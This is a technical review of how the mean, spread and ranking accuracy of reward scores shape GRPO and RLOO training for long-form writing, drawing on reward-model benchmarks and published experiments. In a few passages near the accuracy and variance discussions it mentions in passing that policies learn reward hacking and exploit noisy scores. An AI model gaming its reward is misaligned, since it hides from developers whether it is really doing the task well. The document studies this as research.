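# How the Distribution of Reward Scores Affects Reinforcement Learning for Long-Form Text Generation

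## How reward scores become a training signal

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own output. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring system gives each response a number called the reward, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. Developers use this method to train models for long-form generation, which means writing stories, reports and other texts of hundreds or thousands of words. Researchers disagree about whether the average, spread, maximum, minimum or order of the rewards matters most for training a model to write well. One claim is that how well the reward distinguishes between responses to the same prompt can matter more than its average level. Much of the support for this claim, and one serious difficulty with it, come from the arithmetic of a single training step.

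### Scoring without an answer key

In mathematics the reward can be simple. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave a response a reward of 1 if it contained the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. No program can check a story that way. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ACE-RL*, give the example of a request for a 3,000-word novel about a struggling young couple with an ending in the style of O. Henry. A program can count the words, but it takes judgement to decide whether the ending has the right ironic twist.

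Each response receives a single score, even if it opens well and ends badly. The instructions in Chen and colleagues' training set ask for 2,269 words on average, and their model writes 32 responses to each. If the responses are as long as requested, the training algorithm receives only 32 scores for about 73,000 words. Each score is available only when the response is complete, which is why *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) treats a whole response as one action.

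One source of scores is a reward model, which is trained, usually on human preferences, to output a number for a response. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Training then minimises −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where r is the model's score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt does not change the loss. The preference data therefore do not determine the model's average score for a prompt.

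An LLM judge is a general language model that scores or compares responses by following a written instruction. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which trains models for writing and roleplay, uses Qwen3.5-27B as the judge. The prompt specifies a "severe but fair" grader and describes each band of a scale from 0 to 1. For example, a score between 0.40 and 0.55 means partial but flawed, and one between 0.55 and 0.70 means adequate but generic, thin or uneven. These scores have a stated meaning, which a reward model's scores lack, but the judge may still use only part of the scale.

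A rubric, or checklist, is a list of criteria that a judge applies one by one before a formula combines the verdicts. Chen and colleagues use a language model to turn each instruction into a rubric averaging about five items, some explicit in the request and some implied by it. A second model marks each item as fully met (1), partially met (0.5) or not met (0). The average of these marks makes up half of the reward, and closeness to the requested length makes up the other half. Li and colleagues observe that the same criteria produce different score distributions depending on whether the judge gives continuous scores, checks items one by one or deducts points for flaws.

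### One training step

Both of these writing projects train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. Earlier work relied on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which needs an extra network, typically about as large as the language model, to predict the expected reward. GRPO drops that network and estimates the expected reward by averaging the scores of several responses to the same prompt.

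A step begins with the model in training, called the policy, writing several responses to one prompt. Each response is a rollout and the set of them is a group. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, while Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Variance*, note that even industrial-scale training often stops at 16 or fewer because generating text is expensive. The reward model or judge then scores every rollout, and the algorithm converts each reward into an advantage, a number whose sign sets the direction of the push on that rollout's probability and whose size sets its strength. For a group of G rollouts with rewards R_1 to R_G, the GRPO advantage is

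A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

where std is the standard deviation within the group.

Finally, the algorithm updates the policy, raising the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowering the probability of the rest. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout receives the same advantage, so clumsy sentences in a story with a positive advantage become more likely along with the good ones. To keep the update small, the algorithm uses clipping, which removes the incentive to move a probability far from its previous value in one update. It also penalizes KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has drifted from a reference model. The policy then generates new rollouts, and the cycle repeats.

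The original GRPO formula also divides each rollout's contribution by its length. Liu and colleagues show that this penalizes each token less in a long, low-scoring rollout than in a short one with the same advantage. They studied mathematics, but the same arithmetic applies to stories that differ by several hundred words, so it is a possible cause when a writing model's output grows during training.

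A close relative of GRPO is REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues tested on preference training. It compares each rollout with the average of the other rollouts and does not divide by anything afterwards:

A_i = R_i − (sum of the other rewards) / (G − 1)

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that leaving a rollout's own reward out of the average makes the average independent of that rollout, so the estimate of the gradient (the direction in which to change the policy) is unbiased. The RLOO advantage simplifies to G/(G − 1) × (R_i − mean(R)), which is, up to a constant factor, the GRPO advantage without the division by the standard deviation.

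### Why the average drops out

If a lenient judge adds 0.1 to every score in a group, the group's mean also rises by 0.1. Every difference R_i − mean(R) stays the same, as does the standard deviation, so the GRPO and RLOO advantages do not change.

Subtracting an average reward does no harm because a reward common to all responses contributes nothing to the policy gradient. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives response y to a prompt. The policy gradient weights the gradient of log π(y) by the reward of y and averages over responses. If every response earned the same reward b, the result would be b times the sum of π(y) × ∇log π(y), which equals b times the sum of ∇π(y). That sum is zero because the probabilities of all possible responses always add up to 1, so the policy cannot make them all more likely at once. Liu and colleagues give the derivation token by token. Subtracting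 the common part is useful because it removes random fluctuation from the gradient estimate.

For example, two judges might rank the same four stories in the same order, but one bunches the scores near the top and the other spreads them out.

| | Bunched scores | Spread-out scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 0.80, 0.82, 0.84, 0.86 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 |
| Mean | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation | 0.022 | 0.224 |
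| GRPO advantages | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| RLOO advantages | −0.040, −0.013, 0.013, 0.040 | −0.40, −0.13, 0.13, 0.40 |

The higher mean of the bunched scores buys nothing under either method. Under RLOO the spread-out scores push ten times harder. Under GRPO the two judges are interchangeable, because the spread-out scores equal ten times the bunched ones minus 7.8, and the formula cancels both the multiplication and the subtraction. (The table uses the standard deviation that divides by G. The version that divides by G − 1 would give outer values of 1.16 for both judges.)

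GRPO preserves the relative spacing of the rewards. Rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 yield advantages of −0.58 for each of the three stories with equal rewards and 1.73 for the best one. This training signal differs from the one in the evenly spaced case, even though the same story scores highest in both.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that low reward variance slows training, and *MMR1* (2025) likewise ties expected progress on a prompt to the variance of its rewards. Both arguments concern gradients without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so they don't explain why the size of the original spread would matter under GRPO. GRPO rescales every group to the same standard deviation, so the bunched judge's gap of 0.02 between neighbouring stories counts for as much as the other judge's gap of 0.2. Whether that is harmless depends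 on how much of the 0.02 is noise.

Liu and colleagues remove the division by the group's standard deviation because it gives extra weight to prompts whose rewards barely differ, and Zeng and colleagues cite later work in which leaving it out did not hurt performance. *C-GRPO* (2026) subtracts each group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch (all prompts and rollouts in one step). If the two groups in the table belonged to different prompts in the same batch, the outer advantages under this rule would be about ±0.19 for the bunched group and ±1.89 for the other, so the tenfold ratio would remain. How much the size of the spread matters therefore depends partly on the standard deviation term in the training code.

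### Groups in which every rollout ties

When all rollouts in a group earn the same reward, the numerator and denominator of the GRPO formula are both zero. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, follow standard practice and set the advantages to zero. The formula in Zeng and colleagues adds a small constant to the standard deviation, which also makes the advantages zero. Such a zero-variance group takes as much compute to generate and score as any other but gives the policy no reward signal, whether its rollouts all score 0.95 or all score 0.10. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that these groups shrink the effective batch size, which makes the gradient estimate from the remaining groups noisier.

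With a right-or-wrong reward, a group ties whenever all its answers are right or all are wrong. Ties are also common with graded scores for writing, although exact ties on a continuous scale ought to be rare. When Li and colleagues scored writing responses from a policy that had not yet begun reinforcement learning, 18.8% of the groups had zero variance under a checklist, and 50.0% did under continuous rubric scoring. A nominally continuous scale can therefore leave half the groups with no training signal at the start of training.

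### Spread within a prompt and between prompts

A developer who plots all the rewards from a batch sees one distribution, and its width can mislead. The variance of the whole batch splits exactly into two parts when the groups are of equal size:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance of the group means

We can again treat the two groups in the table as responses to different prompts. Their within-group variances are 0.0005 and 0.05, which average 0.025. Their means, 0.83 and 0.50, have a variance of 0.027. More than half of the total variance of 0.052 therefore comes from the difference between the prompts' mean scores.

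The policy can only shift probability among responses to a given prompt, so between-prompt variance in reward does not indicate which response is better. Suppose a judge gives every poem 0.9 and every business report 0.4. A batch with equal numbers of each has a standard deviation of 0.25, which looks like a useful spread on a plot, but all responses to the same prompt get the same score, so the policy learns nothing. The policy cannot use the higher scores for poems because the user chooses whether to ask for a poem or a report.

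The claim about telling responses apart therefore concerns the spread of rewards within a group. Razin and colleagues define reward variance for one prompt and one policy, and show that it equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently sampled rollouts. This variance depends on both the reward and the policy, so a judge may distinguish well between a weak writer's responses but give almost identical scores to everything a stronger writer produces.

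Li and colleagues scored 128 writing responses with one general set of criteria. The standard deviation was 0.061 across all the responses but only 0.026 among responses to the same prompt. Squaring these figures suggests that differences between responses to the same prompt made up roughly a fifth of the total variance, and differences between prompts made up the rest.

The spread of rewards between prompts can help in estimating what the policy usually earns on each prompt. With only a few rollouts, a group's average is an unreliable estimate. Zeng and colleagues improve it by mixing in the average reward from the other prompts in the batch. They give that average more weight when rewards vary a lot within prompts, and less when the prompts differ a lot from one another. This reduces random fluctuation in the updates without changing their expected direction.

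A judge's uncertainty about a single response is different from both parts of the variance. For example, a judge that scores the same story five times might return 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7. When each rollout is scored only once, this uncertainty becomes part of the within-group spread and can't be distinguished from a difference in quality. Four equally good stories can receive four different scores, and GRPO will favor the one that scored highest by chance. A wide within-group spread therefore doesn't prove that the judge is discriminating, that is, giving different scores to same-prompt responses that really do differ in quality.

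### Where the average still counts

The average reward still matters because the policy is trained to increase its expected reward, and a rising mean shows that it has become better at earning reward. But the level of the mean at a given step provides no training signal.

That holds only if the algorithm compares rollouts with others for the same prompt. Some methods subtract the average of the whole batch instead. If the two groups in the table are responses to different prompts and make up the batch, that average is 0.665. All four rollouts in the bunched group then receive positive advantages, from 0.135 to 0.195. The best rollout in the other group, with a reward of 0.8, gets the same advantage as the worst in the bunched group, 0.135. These errors, caused by differences between prompts, tend to cancel over many samples for the same reason that a constant reward has no effect, but they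 add noise to any single step.

The average also limits the spread. For a reward R between 0 and 1, R² is never larger than R. The variance equals the mean of R² minus the square of the mean, so it cannot exceed

mean × (1 − mean)

When scores range from 0 to 1, their mean limits how large their standard deviation can be. The largest possible standard deviation is 0.5 at a mean of 0.5, 0.3 at a mean of 0.9, and about 0.1 at a mean of 0.99. Rewards reach this limit only when every score is either 0 or 1. The limit also shrinks as the mean approaches 0, which happens when a task is so hard that almost every response fails.

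If a policy passes a prompt 99% of the time under a pass-or-fail reward, about 92% of its groups of eight rollouts will contain only passes and provide no signal. At a 50% pass rate, fewer than 1% of such groups would have identical scores. A developer who sees an average reward close to the maximum therefore has reason to check how many groups still contain different scores.

A moderate average does not guarantee that scores are widely spread. The 128 writing responses had a mean score of 0.687, which would permit a standard deviation of up to 0.46, but Li and colleagues measured only 0.061. The judge placed most of the texts in a narrow band well below the top of the scale, so the scale's upper limit does not explain the small spread.

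## The view that a reward should above all rank responses correctly

If a reward gives the worse of two stories the higher score, training makes the worse story more likely, however far apart the two scores are. This is the basic argument for judging a reward by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks in the same order as a reference judgment. Most reward-model benchmarks measure accuracy, which lets developers compare rewards without doing a training run with each one.

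### How accuracy is measured

Take two responses to the same prompt, y and y′. Let r be the reward under test and r* the reference score. The reward ranks the pair correctly when

sign(r(y) − r(y′)) = sign(r*(y) − r*(y′))

and accuracy is the share of pairs for which this holds. The reference can be a human preference or a checkable fact. In many experiments it is another reward model, which stands in for human readers because they are expensive.

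The formula uses only the sign of the difference between two scores, so the size of the difference doesn't affect accuracy. In the earlier example, the judge with bunched scores and the judge with spread-out scores are equally accurate.

The formula also requires the reward to tie when the reference ties. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits accuracy into two parts. Discriminative ability is the probability that the better response scores higher, and specificity is the probability that two equally good responses score the same. Benchmarks usually assume that one response is best, so they measure only discriminative ability. A reward model can do very well on them while giving different scores to equally good stories.

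### What ranking errors cost

Razin and colleagues trained three small language models with four public reward models, using a fifth, ArmoRM, as the reference for true quality. For all three language models, RM-Gemma-2B gave the widest spread of scores within prompts and the largest gain in the score used for training. When Pythia-1B was trained with RM-Gemma-2B, that score rose by 0.47 on average, but true quality rose by only 0.11. GRM-Gemma-2-2B had the narrowest spread but had ranked 70% of Pythia-1B's response pairs correctly, against 64% for RM-Gemma-2B. Training Pythia-1B with GRM-Gemma-2-2B raised the training score by 0.32 and true quality by 0.18, so in this case the more accurate reward model produced the better policy.

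The case for accuracy is strongest in best-of-N selection, where a model writes N responses to a prompt and the one with the highest reward is selected, without any training. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal here. Such a reward ranks the responses by true quality, so the highest-scoring response is also the best one. The distance between the scores does not affect the choice.

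The proof covers only perfect accuracy. Among imperfect rewards, it also matters where in the ranking the errors occur. Suppose the true order of four candidate stories, from best to worst, is A, B, C, D. A reward that orders them B, A, C, D ranks five of the six pairs correctly but puts the wrong story first. A reward that orders them A, D, C, B ranks only three pairs correctly but still puts the best story first.

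Accuracy also helps during training. Razin and colleagues found that accurate rewards typically brought a policy to a given level of true quality with less KL divergence from its starting point, probably because an inaccurate reward also pushes the policy towards changes that don't improve quality. Less divergence helps preserve abilities the model already had. However, even a perfectly accurate reward can train a policy slowly if it gives the policy's responses nearly the same score.

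### Whose responses the test uses

On-policy accuracy measures how well a reward model ranks the current policy's responses, which are the only ones it scores during training. Benchmarks mostly contain responses from other models, so they measure off-policy accuracy, and the two measures can favor different reward models. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model entirely on pairs of responses from the starting policy and another entirely on pairs from other models. The first ranked 66% of the policy's pairs and 63% of the other models' pairs correctly. The second ranked 59% and 76% correctly, so a benchmark would favor it. Yet rewards like the second were less effective for training and tended to cause reward hacking. The second model also produced half the reward variance of the first on the policy's responses, so the experiment does not show how much of the harm came from low on-policy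 accuracy.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports a similar problem with judges for mathematics. Judges trained on responses from a model weaker or stronger than the policy improved on held-out data of the same kind, but using them did not improve results on downstream tasks.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found less reason to test reward models on the policy's own responses. They built ten reward models by flipping different shares of the labels in one training set, then used each in turn as the reference for the other nine. Accuracy on an existing benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome of best-of-N selection and 0.61 with the outcome of PPO training. When they replaced the benchmark's responses with the policy's own, the correlation for PPO rose only to 0.65, within the margin of error, and the correlation for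 best-of-N fell to 0.64.

The design may explain the difference. All ten reward models had the same base model and differed mainly in label noise, so a model that ranked responses from one source well probably ranked those from other sources well too. Razin and colleagues compared reward models that had learned from different sources of responses, which is closer to the choice a developer faces among public reward models.

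### Long-form RewardBench

Most accuracy benchmarks use responses of tens to hundreds of tokens. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) is the first one for long-form generation. It covers question answering, answers based on retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning. The prompts come from existing datasets, and Gemini 2.5 Pro filtered them for clarity. More than 15 language models wrote the responses, and the benchmark excludes any shorter than 200 tokens.

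For every task except reasoning, GPT-4o wrote weighted criteria for each prompt and scored the responses against them. Huang and colleagues then grouped one response with three lower-scoring ones and kept the group only if Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated the top response clearly better than each of the others. A reward is correct on an item if it scores the top response above the other three, so random choice would score 25%. Each reasoning item pairs a correct solution with an incorrect one.

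Accuracy on this benchmark therefore measures agreement with two language models, not with human readers. The labels are also hard to reproduce. GPT-4o, which supplied the criteria and scores, picked the chosen response on only 56.9% of the writing items when it saw all four responses together. Length may be a confound, since the chosen writing responses average 2,779 tokens and the rejected ones 2,090, so a reward that scored longer texts higher could gain accuracy from length alone. Huang and colleagues reply that detail is part of quality in long texts.

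Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B, a reward model with about 3 billion parameters, had the best overall score, 74.9%. The leading LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, reached 74.6% and 74.4%. On writing, the top reward model scored 83.1% and the top judge 79.4%. Judges did better on reasoning, where Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 90.2% and most reward models stayed near 70%. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may well do better.

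The judges earned those scores by selection, which means seeing all four responses and naming the best. Huang and colleagues also had them score each response separately, and accuracy on the writing items fell sharply:

| Judge | Selection | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.2% | 36.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.9% | 40.9% |
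| GPT-4o | 56.9% | 40.3% |

(The published scoring results for Claude Opus 4 are inconsistent: its overall score is lower than its score on every individual task.)

Huang and colleagues attribute the fall to ties. Judges often gave the same score to several responses, and the benchmark counts an item as wrong if a rejected response ties with the chosen one. This matters for training because a judge that scores each rollout separately uses the weaker mode. The benchmark's scoring accuracy doesn't distinguish ties from reversed rankings, but a tie does less damage than a reversed ranking, which pushes the policy towards the worse text.

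In a further test of how well rewards reflect a single kind of flaw in a long text, Huang and colleagues inserted false or harmful statements into responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and put harmless counterparts in the same places in the preferred versions. GPT-4o became less accurate as the responses grew longer, and it missed more errors in the middle than at either end. A Skywork reward model lost less accuracy as length increased but was most accurate when the error came near the end. Training a policy on such scores would correct mistakes less strongly in some parts of a long report than in others.

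Huang and colleagues chose the one-against-three format because earlier research had found a gap between benchmark scores and practical results. They did not use the rewards for best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning, so the benchmark provides no evidence that a higher score leads to better long-form writing.

### What benchmark scores predict

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran those tests in *RewardBench 2*, though mostly on shorter tasks. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety, and most items again compare one good response with three bad ones. They used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. Benchmark score and task performance had a correlation of 0.87, which is consistent with the argument that ranking is what matters in best-of-N.

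In training, however, higher benchmark accuracy often made little difference. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The least accurate reward models gave worse results, so the benchmark helped to rule them out. But reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, which scored about the same as a comparable model trained directly on the preference data (60.3).

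The policy performed considerably worse when the reward model came from a different model lineage or had learned from different kinds of prompts. For this reason, some of the benchmark's top-scoring reward models did little to improve the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary for successful training but not sufficient. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy instead of using the finished model.

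*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with results after training. The correlation depends partly on the benchmark. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests rewards against individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate more strongly with both best-of-N and PPO results than scores on other benchmarks do.

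### The Accuracy Paradox

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known challenge to the emphasis on ranking accuracy in long-form work. The researchers trained T5 language models of three sizes to answer ambiguous factual questions from several source passages. The reward models used Longformer, a network designed for long inputs, and scored responses for relevance, factuality or completeness. Stopping the reward models' training at different points gave accuracies of 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. For all three qualities and all three model sizes, the best T5 model came from training with a moderately accurate reward model rather than the most accurate one.

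Chen, Zhu and colleagues suggest that highly accurate reward models cause overfitting, while moderately accurate ones give more varied rewards and encourage the policy to explore. The evidence for this is weak. They measured accuracy on held-out test data, where an overfitted reward model should do worse. For relevance and completeness, the reward model that trained the best policy did give more variable scores than the most accurate one. For factuality, they report less variability in the results section but more in the analysis that follows. The training code also rescaled the rewards to a standard spread, which probably removed much of any difference in raw variance before the rewards reached the policy.

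A more basic problem is how the policies were measured. Chen, Zhu and colleagues scored them with separate reward models that were 69.6% accurate for relevance, 77.8% for factuality and 70.9% for completeness. These evaluators were barely more accurate than the best reward models under test, so a policy could score lower because of the evaluator's errors. The study also lists only one random seed. If chance variation between runs is large, the best-scoring policy will usually come from one of the intermediate reward models, simply because there are many of them and only one most accurate model. The task counts as long-form question answering, but the answers were limited to 200 tokens, far less than a story or report.

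Later work confirmed that accuracy alone poorly predicts training results. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four policies with 13 reward models each and repeated every run three times. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true quality stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even though they measured accuracy on the training prompts. They again used a reward model as the reference for true quality, but the result held with a different reference and with a GPT model as the judge.

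Moderate accuracy is not desirable in itself, according to the same research. Razin and colleagues prove that at almost any level of accuracy, some rewards train a policy quickly and others slowly. Shang and colleagues show how a particular ranking error can help. In a simplified policy, the push on a response equals its probability times its advantage (its reward minus the policy's average reward). Suppose a generic but competent story has probability 0.2 and reward 0.8, an excellent one has probability 0.001 and reward 1, and everything else earns −1. The average reward is then about −0.64, and the push on the generic story is about 175 times as strong as the push on the excellent one. The policy comes to produce generic stories and may take a very long time to stop. If the reward wrongly gives the generic story −1 as well, only the excellent story gains probability.

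That benefit depends on where the error occurs. Giving a bad story a high score also lowers accuracy, and it leads to reward hacking. Shang and colleagues therefore tested a version of accuracy that doesn't count a ranking error if all the rejected responses score below the policy's average reward, since training rarely makes such responses more likely. This version usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them was also below 0.4.

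Viswanathan and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the claim that varied rewards explain the paradox. They argue that variance helps when it comes from differences in quality and harms when it comes from different scores for equally good responses, which a policy can learn to exploit. A less accurate reward model with more varied scores could therefore train a better or a worse policy, depending on which kind of variance it adds.

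## The view that a reward should separate the model's own responses

The policy gradient depends on the distance between two scores, which accuracy does not measure. Razin and colleagues therefore argue that a good reward must both rank responses correctly and give clearly different scores to the responses that the current policy is likely to generate. They measure this separation with reward variance, prove that training is slow when the variance is low, and compare its effect with that of accuracy in experiments.

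### Reward variance

For one prompt and one policy, let V be the average reward of the policy's responses. The reward variance is

Var(r) = E[(r(y) − V)²]

where r(y) is the reward of response y and E denotes the average over responses that the policy samples. As noted earlier, this equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently sampled responses, y and y′:

Var(r) = ½ E[(r(y) − r(y′))²]

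This follows from expanding the square. The terms r(y)² and r(y′)² have the same average, and r(y) × r(y′) averages V² because the two samples are independent. Half the average squared difference is therefore E[r(y)²] − V², which is the variance. If the variance is 0.02, for example, the rewards of two stories typically differ by about 0.2, the square root of 2 × 0.02.

The variance of the reward weights each response by its probability. Suppose a policy writes a story that scores 0.5 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and a story that scores 1 in the remaining case. The two rewards differ by half the scale, but the variance is only 0.00025.

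Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100 and adds no information about which responses are better. Comparing the variance of two reward models therefore makes sense only after putting their scores on a common scale.

### Why low variance makes the gradient vanish

This theory is based on a proof by Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, that when the reward variance for a prompt is close to zero, the gradient for that prompt is also close to zero.

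The gradient of V is the average of r(y) × ∇log π(y), where π(y) is the policy's probability of writing y. As shown earlier, a common shift in the rewards leaves it unchanged, so

∇V = E[(r(y) − V) × ∇log π(y)]

When the variance is low, r(y) − V is usually small. The other factor, ∇log π(y), cannot grow large enough to compensate. A language model turns its raw scores for the possible next tokens, called logits, into probabilities with the softmax function. Under softmax, the vector of derivatives of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits is never longer than 2. Let J be the largest factor by which a small change in the model's parameters can change the logits. For a response of L tokens, ∇log π(y) is then no longer than 2LJ, and

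‖∇V‖ ≤ 2LJ × E|r(y) − V| ≤ 2LJ × std(r)

where std(r) is the square root of the reward variance. The average reward V does not appear in the bound. A policy stuck far below the best possible reward can therefore have as weak a gradient as a policy that has almost reached it.

The published proof instead separates responses with rewards close to V, which contribute little, from outliers, which are rare when the variance is low. The resulting bound, 6LJ × std(r)^(2/3), is looser but has the same consequence.

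Supervised training on example answers avoids this problem because it raises the log-probability of a given answer directly. The gradient can stay large even if the policy almost never writes such an answer. PPO has the problem, at least at the start of each iteration. Adam, the usual optimizer, doesn't solve it because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so prompts with low reward variance still contribute little compared with the others.

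Razin, Zhou and colleagues looked for the effect in seven text-generation datasets, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets contained many prompts on which the starting model earned low rewards that barely varied. On two of them, the initial standard deviation of a prompt's reward correlated with the size of the change in its average reward during reinforcement learning, with coefficients of 0.48 and 0.46. For supervised training, the coefficients were 0.05 and 0.16.

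The model might improve slowly on such prompts only because it never samples a good answer. To rule this out, the researchers used classification tasks with so few possible outputs that they could compute the exact gradient. Reinforcement learning still made very slow progress on the low-variance inputs.

On NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about stories, reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.10, and the usual remedies, a higher learning rate and more random sampling, did not improve on that. Supervised training beforehand addressed the low reward variance by changing the policy rather than the reward, and it raised the average to 0.54. A shorter supervised phase, with 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the steps, reached 96% of the reward achieved with the full phase.

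### Three theorems about training time

A small gradient at the start doesn't prove that training will be slow, since the gradient might grow quickly. Razin and colleagues close this gap for an idealized form of training with exact gradients and infinitely small steps. They ask how long it takes to raise the average reward on a prompt by a fixed amount, and prove that

time ≥ C / (L²J²) × (average initial variance)^(−1/3)

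Here L is the maximum response length, J is the largest value that the factor from the previous bound takes during training, and the variance is averaged over the training prompts. C depends on the required gain and the strength of the KL penalty. If the variance is 1,000 times lower, the minimum time is 10 times longer.

The proof shows that the variance grows at a rate at most proportional to its own 4/3 power, so a low variance stays low for a long time and the parameters hardly change. The policy therefore cannot improve much by any measure during that time, so the minimum time applies to true quality as well as to the reward used in training.

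The guarantee is weak for long texts because the minimum time is inversely proportional to the square of the maximum length, L. Doubling L cuts the guaranteed minimum to a quarter, but this does not mean that policies learn faster from longer responses.

Perfect accuracy does not remove the obstacle. To prove this, Razin and colleagues use a simplified "tabular" policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every possible response, and construct two rewards for it:

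- An accurate reward ranks all responses correctly but squeezes their scores into an interval of width 1/T. Its variance is at most 1/T², so the time needed for a given gain in true quality grows at least in proportion to T, which can be as large as one likes.
- An inaccurate reward gives one excellent response a score of 1 and ranks all the others in the wrong order, with scores near 0. Among N possible responses, it orders only a share 2/N of the pairs correctly. Yet the time needed is at most proportional to 1/p, where p is the initial probability of the excellent response, because no other response scores above the average.

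A similar construction shows that the best reward depends on the starting policy. In it, two responses, A and B, are both excellent. One reward gives A a score of 1 and everything else −1, and another does the same for B. A policy that already writes A fairly often but almost never writes B improves quickly with the reward for A and arbitrarily slowly with the reward for B. For a policy with the opposite probabilities, the reward for B is better. Both policies can start with the same average quality, so a benchmark that ignores the policy cannot identify the better reward.

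These comparisons are a poor guide to how fast training on long texts would be. If every token of a 1,000-token story has probability 0.5, the story's probability p is about 10^−301, so even the "fast" time of 1/p would be about 10^301. A tabular policy also learns nothing about one story from another, whereas a real language model that learns to write one good ending becomes more likely to write similar ones.

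### Six reward models for one policy

To test the theory on real language models, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, to follow instructions. ArmoRM again stood in for true quality, and it labelled the response pairs used to train five reward models. The share of prompts whose pairs came from the starting policy ranged from 100% for one reward model to 0% for another, and an existing dataset supplied the pairs for the remaining prompts. The reward models at these two extremes are the ones compared earlier.

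They made a sixth reward model by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the training prompts. This doesn't change how the responses to each prompt are ranked, but it makes the scores on those prompts almost equal.

| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% from the policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
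| 50% from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% from the policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Razin and colleagues divided each reward by its standard deviation across 5,000 responses, ten for each of 500 prompts, to put the rewards on one scale. Every reward therefore has a total variance of 1, and the reward variance in the table is the share that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. This share is 63% for the first reward model and 26% for ArmoRM. The rest comes from differences between prompts.

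Training used RLOO with two responses per prompt, each of at most 512 tokens. After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the score used for training and at 0.83 with the gain in true quality. Accuracy correlated negatively with the gain in true quality, at −0.28 when measured on the policy's own responses and −0.51 when measured on the dataset's. An average of reward variance and accuracy was the best predictor of the gain in true quality, with a correlation of 0.94.

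These correlations cover only six reward models, and the compressed version of ArmoRM has a large influence on them. The five trained reward models rank in the same order by reward variance as by accuracy on the policy's responses, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of variance from the benefit of accuracy among them. Only the compressed reward combines perfect accuracy with low variance. The policy's slow progress under this reward confirms that extreme compression is harmful, but few developers would choose a reward that gives responses nearly tied scores on half of the prompts.

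Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with the smaller Pythia-1B in four variants. Reward variance continued to predict the gain in the training score but was a much weaker predictor of true quality:

| Experiment | Variance and gain in training score | Variance and gain in true quality | Variance averaged with accuracy, and gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
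| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on the reward models' data | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, another reward model as true quality | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, rewards rescaled to equal average variance within prompts | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.81 |

In the variant where the policy had learned from the reward models' data, the five trained reward models had similar variances, from 0.69 to 0.76, although their accuracy on the policy's responses ranged from 57% to 70%. Razin and colleagues attribute the low correlations to this similarity in variance. Ordinary reward models can therefore differ considerably in accuracy but very little in variance, and when they do, variance is of little help in choosing between them.

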